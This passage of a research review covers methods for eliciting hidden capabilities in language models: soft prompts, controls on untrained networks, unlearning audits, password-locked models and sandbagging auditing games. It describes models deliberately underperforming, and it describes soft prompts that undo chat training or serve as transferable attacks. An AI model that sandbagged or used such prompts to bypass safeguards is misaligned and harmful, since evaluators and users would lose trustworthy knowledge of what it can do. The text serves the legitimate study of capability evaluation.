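Petrov and colleagues also conclude that prompts and prefixes cannot steer a model towards new adversarial behaviours, and that successful attacks with text prompts therefore show that safety training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them. The conclusion about attacks is plausible, but "new" here excludes new combinations of skills the model already has. The training data did not include the task of sorting and then adding 1, yet a prefix produced this behaviour 93% of the time. A language model trained on a large share of the internet has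 far more skills to combine, and some combinations could be dangerous even if none appeared in training.

### Coin flips with a known best score

Genewein and colleagues tested their Bayesian theory on an even simpler task, predicting coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. They trained two networks on sequences of 100 flips, using a new random coin of the kind described above for each sequence. One network was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory.

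They then froze both networks and optimized prompts of six text tokens or six soft vectors for a new source of flips. The prompts were trained on sequences of 50 flips and tested on sequences of 200. There are only 2⁶ = 64 text prompts of six flips, so they tried them all. This exhaustive search certifies the result for text prompts of this length, which is not feasible for language models.

One target was a coin with a 20% chance of heads, for which the ideal predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.2. A short text prompt can't easily produce this constant prediction, because the trained networks approximate the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) for h heads in n flips. After one head and five tails, the rule gives 2/8 = 0.25, and if the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 3/9 ≈ 0.33. After six tails, it gives 1/8 = 0.125. A much longer prompt would bring the prediction closer to 0.2 and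 keep it more stable than six flips can.

In both networks, a soft prompt of six vectors was enough to reach the ideal score, as if the network had already seen a long run of flips from this coin. The prompt did only slightly worse on sequences four times as long as those used to train it.

Genewein and colleagues also tried two more limited kinds of continuous prompt. One allowed only mixtures of heads and tails, and the other allowed any pair of real numbers in place of the usual code for a flip. Neither reached the ideal score. The researchers suspect that the soft prompt did better because each of its vectors has 128 numbers instead of two. Failure with a more limited continuous prompt therefore doesn't show that a soft prompt would also fail.

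The other target was the bag with two kinds of coin from the earlier example. No prompt reached the ideal score in either network, though the soft prompt scored better than no prompt. Lengthening the soft prompt from six vectors to 25 made little difference. Full fine-tuning reached the ideal score, as did rank-4 LoRA on the transformer. In the LSTM, retraining only the layers that encode the input and read out the prediction was enough.

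This null result is unusually well supported. The same search had succeeded on the single coin, a prompt four times as long hardly helped, and the Bayesian theory explains why text prompts must fail. The theory doesn't cover soft prompts, so a better soft prompt could still exist, but the usual explanations for a failed search are less plausible here than for a typical language model.

### Soft prompts that work on untrained networks

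Genewein and colleagues repeated the search on networks with random weights. In an untrained transformer, a soft prompt of six vectors came close to the ideal score both for the two-coin bag and for coins with a uniformly random chance of heads. Performance quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompt. Soft prompts had very little effect in an untrained LSTM. The loss was still falling slowly when training stopped, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that more training would have changed the overall result.

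They conclude that fairly complex prediction methods are "easily available in the untrained net". For random coins, the reason may be simple. If an attention layer attends equally to all n flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, its output is h/n, the share of heads so far. If we add prompt vectors that together get as much attention as two flips and have an average value of 1/2, the output becomes (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is the ideal prediction. After three heads in four flips, for example, it is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The rest of the network still has to turn this number into a probability, but attention can compute the number without any training. An LSTM has no built-in step that averages over all earlier flips, which may be why prompting it is harder.

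Six vectors were enough here, whereas Hsu and Lai's prompts for untrained networks can need one for every stored data point.

A prompt can also supply arbitrary facts to a random transformer. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorize n question-and-answer pairs with a prompt whose length grows roughly in proportion to √(nN), where N is the sequence length. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 pairs with a sequence length of 100 would take about 1,000 vectors, and 40,000 pairs would take about 2,000. This doesn't contradict Meyer and colleagues' linear limit, which assumes fixed precision, because each vector has to carry more information as n grows. In the paper's experiments on randomly initialized transformers, shorter prompts were enough when the data had a simple underlying structure.

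### Why a random copy is not enough

These results suggest running every successful search again on an untrained copy of the model. *Probing via Prompting* did this for GPT-2 with five tasks about sentence structure. It also included a task that GPT-2 could not have learned in training, because the experimenters gave each distinct word a random part of speech. The table shows the accuracy of prefix-tuning in percent.

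| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random copy | Always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Type of phrase | 86.7 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Role of a phrase in the sentence | 85.5 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Random part of speech for each word | 74.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

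For comparison, the experimenters trained a small classifier on GPT-2's internal vectors. Even with vectors from the random copy, the classifier identified 47.9% of the real parts of speech, compared with only 13.1% for the prefix on that copy. The classifier had learned much of the task by itself, whereas the prefix apparently had not.

The last row of the table makes this less convincing. With a prefix, the trained model gave 74.5% of words the right random label, compared with 7.7% for the random copy. These labels had nothing to do with English, so they must have come from the prefix, and the trained weights made it possible to store and use them. Someone who used the random copy as the only control would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 had already learned the labels.

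The prefix had plenty of room to store labels. It had 200 positions in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, with 768 numbers per vector, for a total of about 1.8 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, it could store one of 48 labels for each of about five million words.

A random network may be bad at using information from its input vectors. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) tested this with a table that assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to pairs of numbers in the same range. A fully trained two-layer transformer memorized 80% of the examples, or 2.9 bits per parameter. A transformer with trained embeddings and all other weights left random memorized 5%, or 0.4 bits per trained parameter. This is another reason to expect that a random copy will understate how much a prompt can teach a trained model, although the experiment didn't test soft prompts.

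### Control runs for a soft prompt study

A study that reports a null result should run the same search, with the same prompt length and settings, on a skill that the model is known to have. That skill should be about as hard to elicit as the one in question, because eliciting a behaviour that the model already shows a quarter of the time is weak evidence that the search could elicit one that it almost never shows.

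The study should also train a small LoRA update on the same examples. If LoRA succeeds, the examples and the loss can teach the task, so they are unlikely to explain why the soft prompt failed. Success would also show that people who can change the weights could obtain the behaviour. If LoRA fails too, the examples may be the problem, and the failed soft prompt search is much harder to interpret.

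If the search succeeds, the random copy is still worth running, but its weights should have the same scale as the model's initial weights. Weights that are too large can make gradient descent fail, as they probably did in Hsu and Lai's fully random network, and the trained model would then look more knowledgeable than it is.

The study should then train a prompt of the same length on random labels, using the trained model, to measure how much that model can learn through a prompt. In GPT-2, prefix-tuning scored only about 20 percentage points higher on real parts of speech than on random ones, so accuracy on familiar words is weak evidence that the model had already learned the real parts of speech.

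As with the French words earlier, a better test uses words that never appeared in the prompt's training examples. Accuracy on the random labels should drop to chance for these words. If it does, and accuracy on the real parts of speech stays high, the model most likely learned the relevant grammar in its own training.

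## Soft prompt measurements on pretrained language models

Nobody can calculate the best possible score of a pretrained language model at a task like chess, so a soft prompt's result can't be compared with a known maximum. Nordby proposes measuring how long a soft prompt must be before the model performs the task. The behaviour is easy to access if a single vector is enough, and hard to access if it takes hundreds. If no length is enough, there may be no way to produce the behaviour through the model's input.

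*Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) had already used soft prompts to measure social bias in the OPT and LLaMA families of language models, without the bias that a person might bring to a handwritten prompt. Nordby adds the idea of using the prompt's length as the measurement.

### Conditional distance and saturation

Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of model M on examples D with the best soft prompt of n vectors. The *conditional distance* is the shortest length at which the loss meets a threshold T:

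C(M, D, T) = smallest n such that L(M, D, n) ≤ T.

Many tasks have no obvious threshold, so Nordby also defines *conditional saturation*, the length at which one more vector makes no meaningful difference:

S(M, D) = smallest n such that L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the cutoff for a meaningful improvement. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order. Read literally, that version would declare saturation as soon as an extra vector lowered the loss.)

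For example, Pythia-70m's loss at predicting chess games was 1.31 with 16 vectors and 1.11 with 64. If the threshold is 1.25, its measured distance lies between 17 and 64. The larger Pythia-160m reached 1.20 with 16 vectors, so its distance is at most 16.

The estimated saturation point depends heavily on ε. Between 64 and 256 vectors, Pythia-70m's chess loss fell by 0.10, or about 0.0005 per vector. With ε = 0.001, the formula would give a saturation point of 255 vectors or fewer. Nordby compares the tested lengths directly and puts saturation at around 512 vectors.

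Because training may miss the best prompt of a given length, a measured distance is only an upper limit on the true one.

### Results for six tasks

Nordby ran all the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Most used Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, and one used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. Training took from 512 steps for the repetition task to 4,096 for chess, far fewer than the 30,000 that Lester and colleagues used.

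The table shows some of the losses on data that the prompts were not trained on. A loss of x means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−x), so 0.16 corresponds to about 85% and 1.4 to about 25%.

| Task | Model | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Pythia-410m | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
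| Repeating a 1-token string | Pythia-410m | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a 5-token string | Pythia-410m | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeating a 9-token string | Pythia-410m | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skipping ahead 8 tokens | Pythia-410m | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path on a board | Pythia-410m | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
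| Predicting chess games | Pythia-160m | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predicting ordinary text after chat training | TinyLlama | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

The first row is a control. Pythia's training had already optimized it to predict text from the same collection, so a prompt should add little. Nordby takes the lack of improvement as evidence that the models weren't sandbagging, which here would mean predicting text worse than they could. The prompts made the predictions slightly worse, probably because prompt training was noisy or incomplete. If training a prompt can leave the loss 0.02 higher than with no prompt, a difference of that size between two prompts may mean very little.

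Repetition was much easier. With one vector, the typical probability of the correct token for the one-token string was 16% in the smallest model and 85% in Pythia-410m. This agrees with Lester and colleagues' finding that larger models need shorter prompts. Pythia-410m jumbled the words of the nine-token string when given one vector. With 64 vectors, it broke off an encyclopedia article about wavenumbers and repeated the string over and over.

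The losses for token skipping fell substantially but stayed high. Giving each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of about 10.8, and Pythia-70m with 64 vectors only got down to 9.75. Nordby saw no obvious pattern in Pythia-410m's outputs and suggests that the prompt may just push the model towards common tokens. A prompt can therefore lower the loss substantially without making the model do the task.

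For pathfinding, the model had to write out moves from A to B on an 8×8 board. A small network computed the prompt from the number of wasted and invalid moves the route should contain. With a 64-vector prompt, Pythia-410m produced one correct route with exactly the requested mistakes, but on another board it output the symbol for "unsolvable" although a path existed. Because the counts don't specify where the wasted moves occur, even a perfect pathfinder would have a loss above zero, which makes it hard to tell from the loss how often the routes were right.

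### When the search fails unevenly

Oddly, with 16 vectors, Pythia-410m had a higher loss on the five-token string (1.40) than on the nine-token string (0.557), which ends with the same words. With a loss threshold of 1, the measured distance is at most 16 for the longer string and between 17 and 64 for the shorter one. An evaluator who took these figures at face value would conclude that a short phrase is harder for the model to repeat than a long one.

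The comparison between models is just as misleading. With 16 vectors on the five-token string, the largest model had a higher loss than Pythia-70m (1.00) and Pythia-160m (0.579). Nordby reports that the loss jumped and sometimes rose again during training on the repetition task, and thinks that different settings and more compute would very likely have made the five-token results consistent. With a 64-vector prompt, the loss fell to 0.0236, which shows that the model can repeat the phrase almost perfectly.

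In pathfinding, 64 vectors did worse than 16 in both larger models. Nordby notes that most of the larger models' losses were still falling when training stopped, so the longer prompt might eventually have caught up. The result therefore doesn't establish that long prompts distract the model or that the behaviour is saturated at 16 vectors.

The token-skipping results contain a similar anomaly. With 64 vectors, Pythia-70m had a loss of 10.3 when skipping two tokens and 9.75 when skipping eight, although nearby tokens are normally easier to predict. If the prompts mainly make common tokens more likely, the prompt trained to skip eight tokens might well have done better at skipping two than the prompt trained to skip two.

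These anomalies were easy to notice because we have some idea of what the results should look like. Nobody has such expectations for a dangerous capability, so an evaluator might record a search that stops at a loss of 1.40 as a limit of the model. The evaluator could catch some of these errors by starting the 64-vector search from the 16-vector prompt plus 48 added vectors and training until the loss stops falling. Repeating each search from several starting points would also help, although, like the earlier restart calculation, it only tests one procedure.

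Nordby also notes that a very long prompt only works if the model can attend accurately to all of its vectors, and that differences between datasets can look like differences in capability. The main obstacle was a lack of computing power.

### Can Pythia play chess?

Loss on chess kept falling at far longer prompt lengths than on any other task. Pythia-70m's loss fell from 2.99 without a prompt to 0.994 with 512 vectors and then levelled off. Pythia-160m's loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.910. But even with this prompt, Pythia-160m struggled to produce valid moves, and many of its outputs turned into non-chess text, such as strings of Japanese characters.

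The notation helps to explain how the loss could fall so far. Each move names two squares, as in e2e4. If every letter and digit is one token, a predictor that knows only this format chooses among eight options each time, so its loss is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 per token. The best soft prompt reached a loss of 0.910 per token, or 3.64 per move. A predictor that knew the rules but nothing about good play would give equal probability to the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, and its loss would be slightly lower, at ln 35 ≈ 3.56 per move. The prompted model could have reached its loss by learning which moves are common.

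In the main text, Nordby suggests that the model has no significant chess ability and that the prompt repurposes "bits and pieces of machinery" to improve surface features such as the format. In a footnote, Nordby offers another explanation, that the model has chess ability but it depends on the notation. A soft prompt would then have to make the model both translate the moves into a format it understands better and use its chess skill, which may be more than a prompt can achieve.

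The losses can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator could repeat the search with the notation that most chess books and websites use, in which e2e4 is written e4, and count legal moves instead of using the loss. If the model then played legal moves, its earlier failure would have been due to the notation.

The length of the prompt also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a separate small network produced each vector of these conditional soft prompts. For Pythia-70m, each network had about 66,000 parameters, so a prompt of 1,024 vectors required training about 68 million parameters, more than three times as many as the model has in its layers. The networks were trained on 28 million tokens of chess games, so some of the apparent chess knowledge may have come from this training rather than from Pythia.

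### Undoing chat training, and a proposed contest

Companies train a language model further to turn it into a chat assistant. Nordby tested whether a soft prompt could undo this training in TinyLlama by training prompts on ordinary web text for both the chat version and the original pretrained model. Without a prompt, the chat version's loss on web text was 0.0245 higher than the original's. With a 64-vector prompt for each model, the difference was 0.0087, about two thirds smaller.

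With the soft prompt, the chat version still wrote dialogues, but it behaved differently. When a malicious instruction came before a question about a large company, the normal chat model praised General Electric, while the prompted version wrote a rambling passage about the power of Goldman Sachs executives. Nobody had trained the prompt to elicit such answers. Nordby takes this as support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow and that input alone can undo it. The samples are suggestive, but the differences in loss are tiny, and a one-vector prompt made both versions worse by more than the remaining gap.

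Nordby has also proposed a contest in which one side fine-tunes a model to show a behaviour in response to certain inputs, and the other tries to elicit that behaviour with soft prompts. If fine-tuning could produce behaviours that soft prompts failed to elicit, that would seriously weaken the case for using soft prompts in dangerous capability evaluations. If large collections of well-tuned soft prompts always elicited the behaviour, evaluators would have more reason to trust them. In another version, the first side would fine-tune the model to block the effects of hostile soft prompts while keeping it useful.

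The contest would measure how often the search misses a prompt that exists, which is what an evaluator most needs to know. If a known text triggers the behaviour, then a working soft prompt exists at the same length and position, so a search there that fails must have missed it.

### Separating knowledge from answer format

A much shorter search can be useful for correcting a known problem with a test. Many benchmarks accept answers only in a certain format, which models that have not yet had chat training often ignore. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) used soft prompts to teach models the format before testing them. The study covered seven models and seven datasets, with prompts of ten vectors trained for 80 steps on about 640 examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the prompt has about 0.0006% as many parameters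 as the model.

In an article of the same title for the AI company Aleph Alpha, Erkan gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mimi has two dozen seashells, Kyle has twice as many, and Leigh takes a third of Kyle's. The base model correctly calculated that Leigh has 16, but then repeated the question and answered 8. The scoring program did not record the 16. With the soft prompt, the model did the calculation once and wrote the answer after the expected marker.

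The researchers scored knowledge and format separately to see what the prompts had changed. To measure knowledge on open-ended questions, they had another language model check whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. On multiple-choice questions, they checked whether the tested model gave the correct option the highest probability. Knowledge measured this way stayed flat during training, while the share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%. This rise took about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and about 80 on open-ended ones.

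The method also helps developers compare base models before weeks of further training. Erkan and colleagues found that ranking models with soft prompts predicted their ranking after full training better than ranking them with ordinary prompts did. Where ordinary prompts seemed to give the same order as full training, the match was largely accidental, because so many scores were near zero that the software sorted the models alphabetically.

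A model can therefore score zero on a benchmark even when its answers clearly show the skill. But the measured knowledge didn't rise, so the study isn't evidence that soft prompts can bring out knowledge that a model never shows. Erkan explains that ten vectors and 80 training steps give the model just enough capacity to learn the format without learning the task. The short training is probably the more important limit, because ten vectors can hold a surprising amount of information.

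### Forcing a model to produce text it has never seen

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a soft prompt of a few vectors can elicit from a model. They studied unlearning, which is further training to remove particular information from a model. They concluded that eliciting the information afterwards with a soft prompt is not reliable evidence that the unlearning failed.

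They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and facts about fictional authors whom the original models had never encountered. For each question, they trained soft vectors placed after the question to produce one specific answer. If 3,000 steps were not enough, they doubled the number of vectors. The average number of vectors needed is in effect a conditional distance. For Llama 2 it was

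- 3.07 in the original model, which had never seen the facts,
- 2.95 after training on the facts,
- between 3.06 and 3.40 after training on the facts and then unlearning them by one of seven methods.

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the distance didn't reveal whether a model had ever known the answer. The distance also depended on how long the search ran. With up to 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

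Chen and colleagues then tried random strings of letters, digits and symbols, which no model could have memorized. A single vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. Some strings needed restarts, but none needed more than ten. A single vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, far more than the roughly 980 bits of information in a random string of 150 characters.

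These results undermine any claim that a behaviour is natural to a model just because one vector elicits it. The training target also matters. Chen and colleagues trained each prompt on the one answer it had to produce, which amounts to writing the answer into the prompt. Like the control runs on random networks, their comparison with a model that lacked the knowledge exposed the problem.

An evaluator of unlearning could avoid this problem by training one shared prompt on half of the supposedly forgotten facts and testing it on the held-out half.

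### Soft prompts and the words nearest to them

The random strings also fit a more general criticism of soft prompts, that they exploit a weakness in how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing the two directly may mislead and that unreadable prompts could let someone manipulate a model unnoticed.

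Nordby accepts the description and replies that the method is meant to exploit the model. That reply is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what any input could make the model do, but less convincing if the evaluator wants to know what people can make it do with words.

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can fail. They chose an unrelated text and trained soft prompts to do a task while staying close to that text. The quantity to minimize was

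task loss + γ × distance from the text's embeddings,

with γ = 0.01. They tried 62 texts on each of five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large. On film reviews, the average accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% without the extra term, and the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The effect was stronger in larger models.

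Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, found the same thing in models that generate, detect or classify images. They trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts. In one case, the word nearest the embedding was "cat", but the model drew a vase. The embeddings mainly affected the last layers of the text encoder and did not work in other models. Trabucco and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause a model to make errors.

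A soft prompt's position in the embedding space is therefore weak evidence of what it does. The words nearest to it may even describe a harmless task while the prompt makes the model perform a harmful one.

### Asking the model what a soft prompt means

More recent methods run the soft prompt through the model and try to interpret the resulting vectors. One is InSPEcT, from *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025). It takes the vectors that the model computes at the prompt's positions in one layer and inserts them into a second run, after a list of short task descriptions. The model then continues the list with another description. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, the model wrote that the task was to identify whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative.

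Ramati and colleagues tested this on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. The descriptions were more accurate for longer prompts and for prompts that performed better. The method could also expose shortcuts that a prompt had learned. When the descriptions mentioned words that were misleadingly associated with one answer in the training data, the model's predictions usually leaned towards that answer. But Ramati and colleagues say the descriptions can't replace the soft prompts, because they don't necessarily make the model produce the right labels.

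Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, measured how much is lost when soft prompts are translated into text. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 to do the translation, using 539 tasks that each had a 20-vector soft prompt and a written description. For each new task, they generated ten translations, picked the one that worked best on training examples and tested it as an ordinary prompt. They scored outputs by how closely their wording matched the correct answer.

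The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and their text translations about 0.22, so the translations kept roughly 32% of the performance. Descriptions from InSPEcT kept 13%. Some translations were almost exactly right and others were completely wrong. For example, a prompt for rating sentences from "terrible" to "great" was translated as an instruction to identify invitations and requests for retweets.

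Poor translation explains only part of the gap. The written task descriptions that served as examples for the translator scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so they too left out most of what made the soft prompts effective. Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that a description specifies the task but not how to solve it. Format may also account for some of the missing performance, as in Erkan's benchmarks. A longer text prompt with worked examples might recover more of it.

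Another approach is to train the soft prompt so that the model can describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) reports experiments on Google's Gemma 3 4B with prompts of four vectors. One prompt was trained to reproduce the effect of the instruction "Be concise." In the usual position, before the user's message, it closed 97% of the gap between the model's behaviour with and without the instruction. However, the model described it poorly, in one case only as "Rewrite."

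The experiment then put the vectors inside phrases such as "Be ___" and "You should ___" during training. The resulting prompt closed 99% of the gap, and the model described it as "Be concise." A prompt that made the model answer in Spanish gave similar results. The third target was a dramatic literary style produced by changing the model's internal activations directly. The usual prompt closed 76% of this gap, and the prompt trained inside phrases closed 66%. The model described the prompt trained inside phrases both as an instruction to imitate the novelist J. G. Ballard and as an instruction to speak for a character who does not exist.

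Two of these three targets came from a short text instruction, so a good description in words was bound to exist for them. The literary style is closer to an evaluator's situation, and the readable prompt reproduced less of that behaviour. An evaluator could still use both an unrestricted search, to find out whether any prompt works, and a search inside phrases, to get suggestions for text prompts.

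### Does it matter if only a soft prompt works?

Someone who can only type text into a chat window can't enter a soft prompt. Nordby suggests that, in principle, some text prompt can often elicit similar behaviour, but the experiments don't test this. The translation results suggest that such a text is hard to find, although a better one may exist. Chen and colleagues note that automated attacks that search over real tokens are worse than soft prompts at forcing a particular answer. Because the search takes so much computation, attackers often use it only to force the opening words of a harmful reply, hoping the model will continue.

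For a text-only service, the risk implied by a soft prompt's success depends on where the content came from. If the evaluator trained the prompt on the answer it produced, its success is almost no evidence about the risk from users, who would need to know the answer already. If the prompt passes a held-out test, a determined user might find words that have the same effect. The evaluator should then turn the soft prompt into as many candidate texts as possible and test those too.

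A successful translation would also create a risk. Soft prompts require access to the weights and rarely work on other models, but text has neither limitation. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translated prompts worked better on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model not used in the training, than on the original model. An evaluator who turns a dangerous soft prompt into readable text may therefore have written an attack that anyone can use, possibly against several companies' models.

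## Tests on language models with deliberately hidden capabilities

Researchers can measure how often elicitation misses a skill by hiding one in a language model and trying to recover it. Most of these tests have used fine-tuning, which has often recovered the skill with very few examples. Hardly any have used soft prompts.

### What the password shows

Greenblatt and colleagues began this line of work with password-locked models. They trained a model to answer well when a particular sentence, the password, appears in the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then try to raise the score without using the password. A convenient measure of success is the share of the gap they recover:

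share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 55% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning recovers 45 of the 50 percentage points hidden by the lock, a share of 90%. A share well above 100% suggests that fine-tuning added something the password doesn't bring out.

The password also makes these models suitable for Nordby's proposed contest, since it guarantees that a working soft prompt exists with the password's length and position. The position matters because Greenblatt and colleagues put the password both before and after the question. A soft prompt placed only before the question might fail even if the search is perfect.

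### One demonstration is often enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition math problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Without the password, the models usually imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The demonstrations for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, so the researchers didn't need examples of the locked model's best work. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference is because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

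The demonstrations didn't have to cover everything the model was hiding. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics usually improved performance in other areas as much as training on 512 examples drawn from all of them. Unlocking also carried over between programming and mathematics, and between subjects with different passwords, though on MMLU the results varied more between subjects. The locks with several passwords were lower in quality, so they may have been easier to undo.

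Greenblatt and colleagues also tested a lock without a password, in which the model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few good examples in Spanish restored its performance. This lock is closer to a natural failure of elicitation, where a model does worse because of how someone asks the question.

### When good demonstrations are missing

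On the code critique task, models fine-tuned on the reference critiques never scored as high as they did with the password. This is probably because the researchers had trained the unlocked model, using feedback on its answers, to write better critiques than the reference ones. When they fine-tuned on the unlocked model's critiques instead, the score came very close to the password score. The quality of the examples had limited the first result, so an evaluator who saw only that experiment would have underestimated the model.

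Weak demonstrations caused the same problem on other tasks. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a less capable model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their score with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality didn't close the gap. This matters if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could write demonstrations for it.

An evaluator who can recognize good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code critiques. It did worse on mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely solves a problem, which leaves few successes to reward.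 Starting with a few medium-quality demonstrations often led to high scores sooner.

### Fine-tuning is not always the strongest method

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more techniques on models that hid either multiple-choice answers or the ability to write code. It also tested a harder lock called circuit-breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal vectors when the password is absent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the study found prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities, but activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, could not.

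The results for fine-tuning were less favourable in a later test on some of the same models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two versions of a Mistral model, one before and one after training to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
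|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the ordinary password locks, putting five examples in the prompt worked better than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Training only the attention heads whose connections to related heads had weakened most during sandbagging was more reliable than both.

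Fine-tuning may have done poorly largely because of the examples used. The models had been locked on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but were fine-tuned on demonstrations from at most 400 MMLU questions, so what they learned had to transfer from one set of questions to the other. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that removing multiple-choice locks takes more examples.

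The best method also varies between models. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform, five examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU accuracy from 27% to 73%, compared with 64% for full fine-tuning. On Mistral-24B, five examples lowered accuracy from 24% to 16%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 68%. An evaluator who relied on only one method would have underestimated one of the two models.

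### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams that the UK AI Security Institute used to test elicitation. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging on some tests. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models, first without any training and then by training the models.

The most successful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct transcript of the task, written by a stronger model. The team trained on this transcript repeatedly and kept the version of the model that scored highest on the evaluation. This method fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time on one of them, and Taylor and colleagues showed that result only after the contest.

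One of the sandbaggers, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and training always raised its score above what it got with the password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. Its score on them rose by 35 percentage points after training but by only 13 with the password, so by the measure above, fine-tuning recovered about 270% of the gap. Fine-tuning must have done more than remove the lock, unless the password failed to bring out everything Oak could do.

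Some benign models also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the weaker comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the moves from the demonstration.

Keeping the best version could also make a benign model appear to improve. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and each test has 100 questions, so scores vary by about 5 points by chance. The best score from ten independent tests will be almost 8 points above the true accuracy on average, even if training has changed nothing. The effect would be smaller in practice because scores from successive rounds of training are not independent. An evaluator should still choose the version on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

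These false alarms help explain why the team correctly classified only two of the five models even after it could use training. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If an evaluator only wants to know how well a model can perform, it may not matter much whether a low score came from sandbagging or from an ordinary failure of elicitation.

The contest also showed that unlocking a model on one task doesn't always unlock it on others. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. But training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model is hiding may therefore need a demonstration for each capability of concern.

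### Unlocking a model by changing a few activations

Le and colleagues revisited activation steering with a method called reference-grafting. They compare a model's internal vectors when it answers honestly with those when it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v in one layer. If h is the model's current vector, v has length 1 and t is the honest average along that direction, they replace h with

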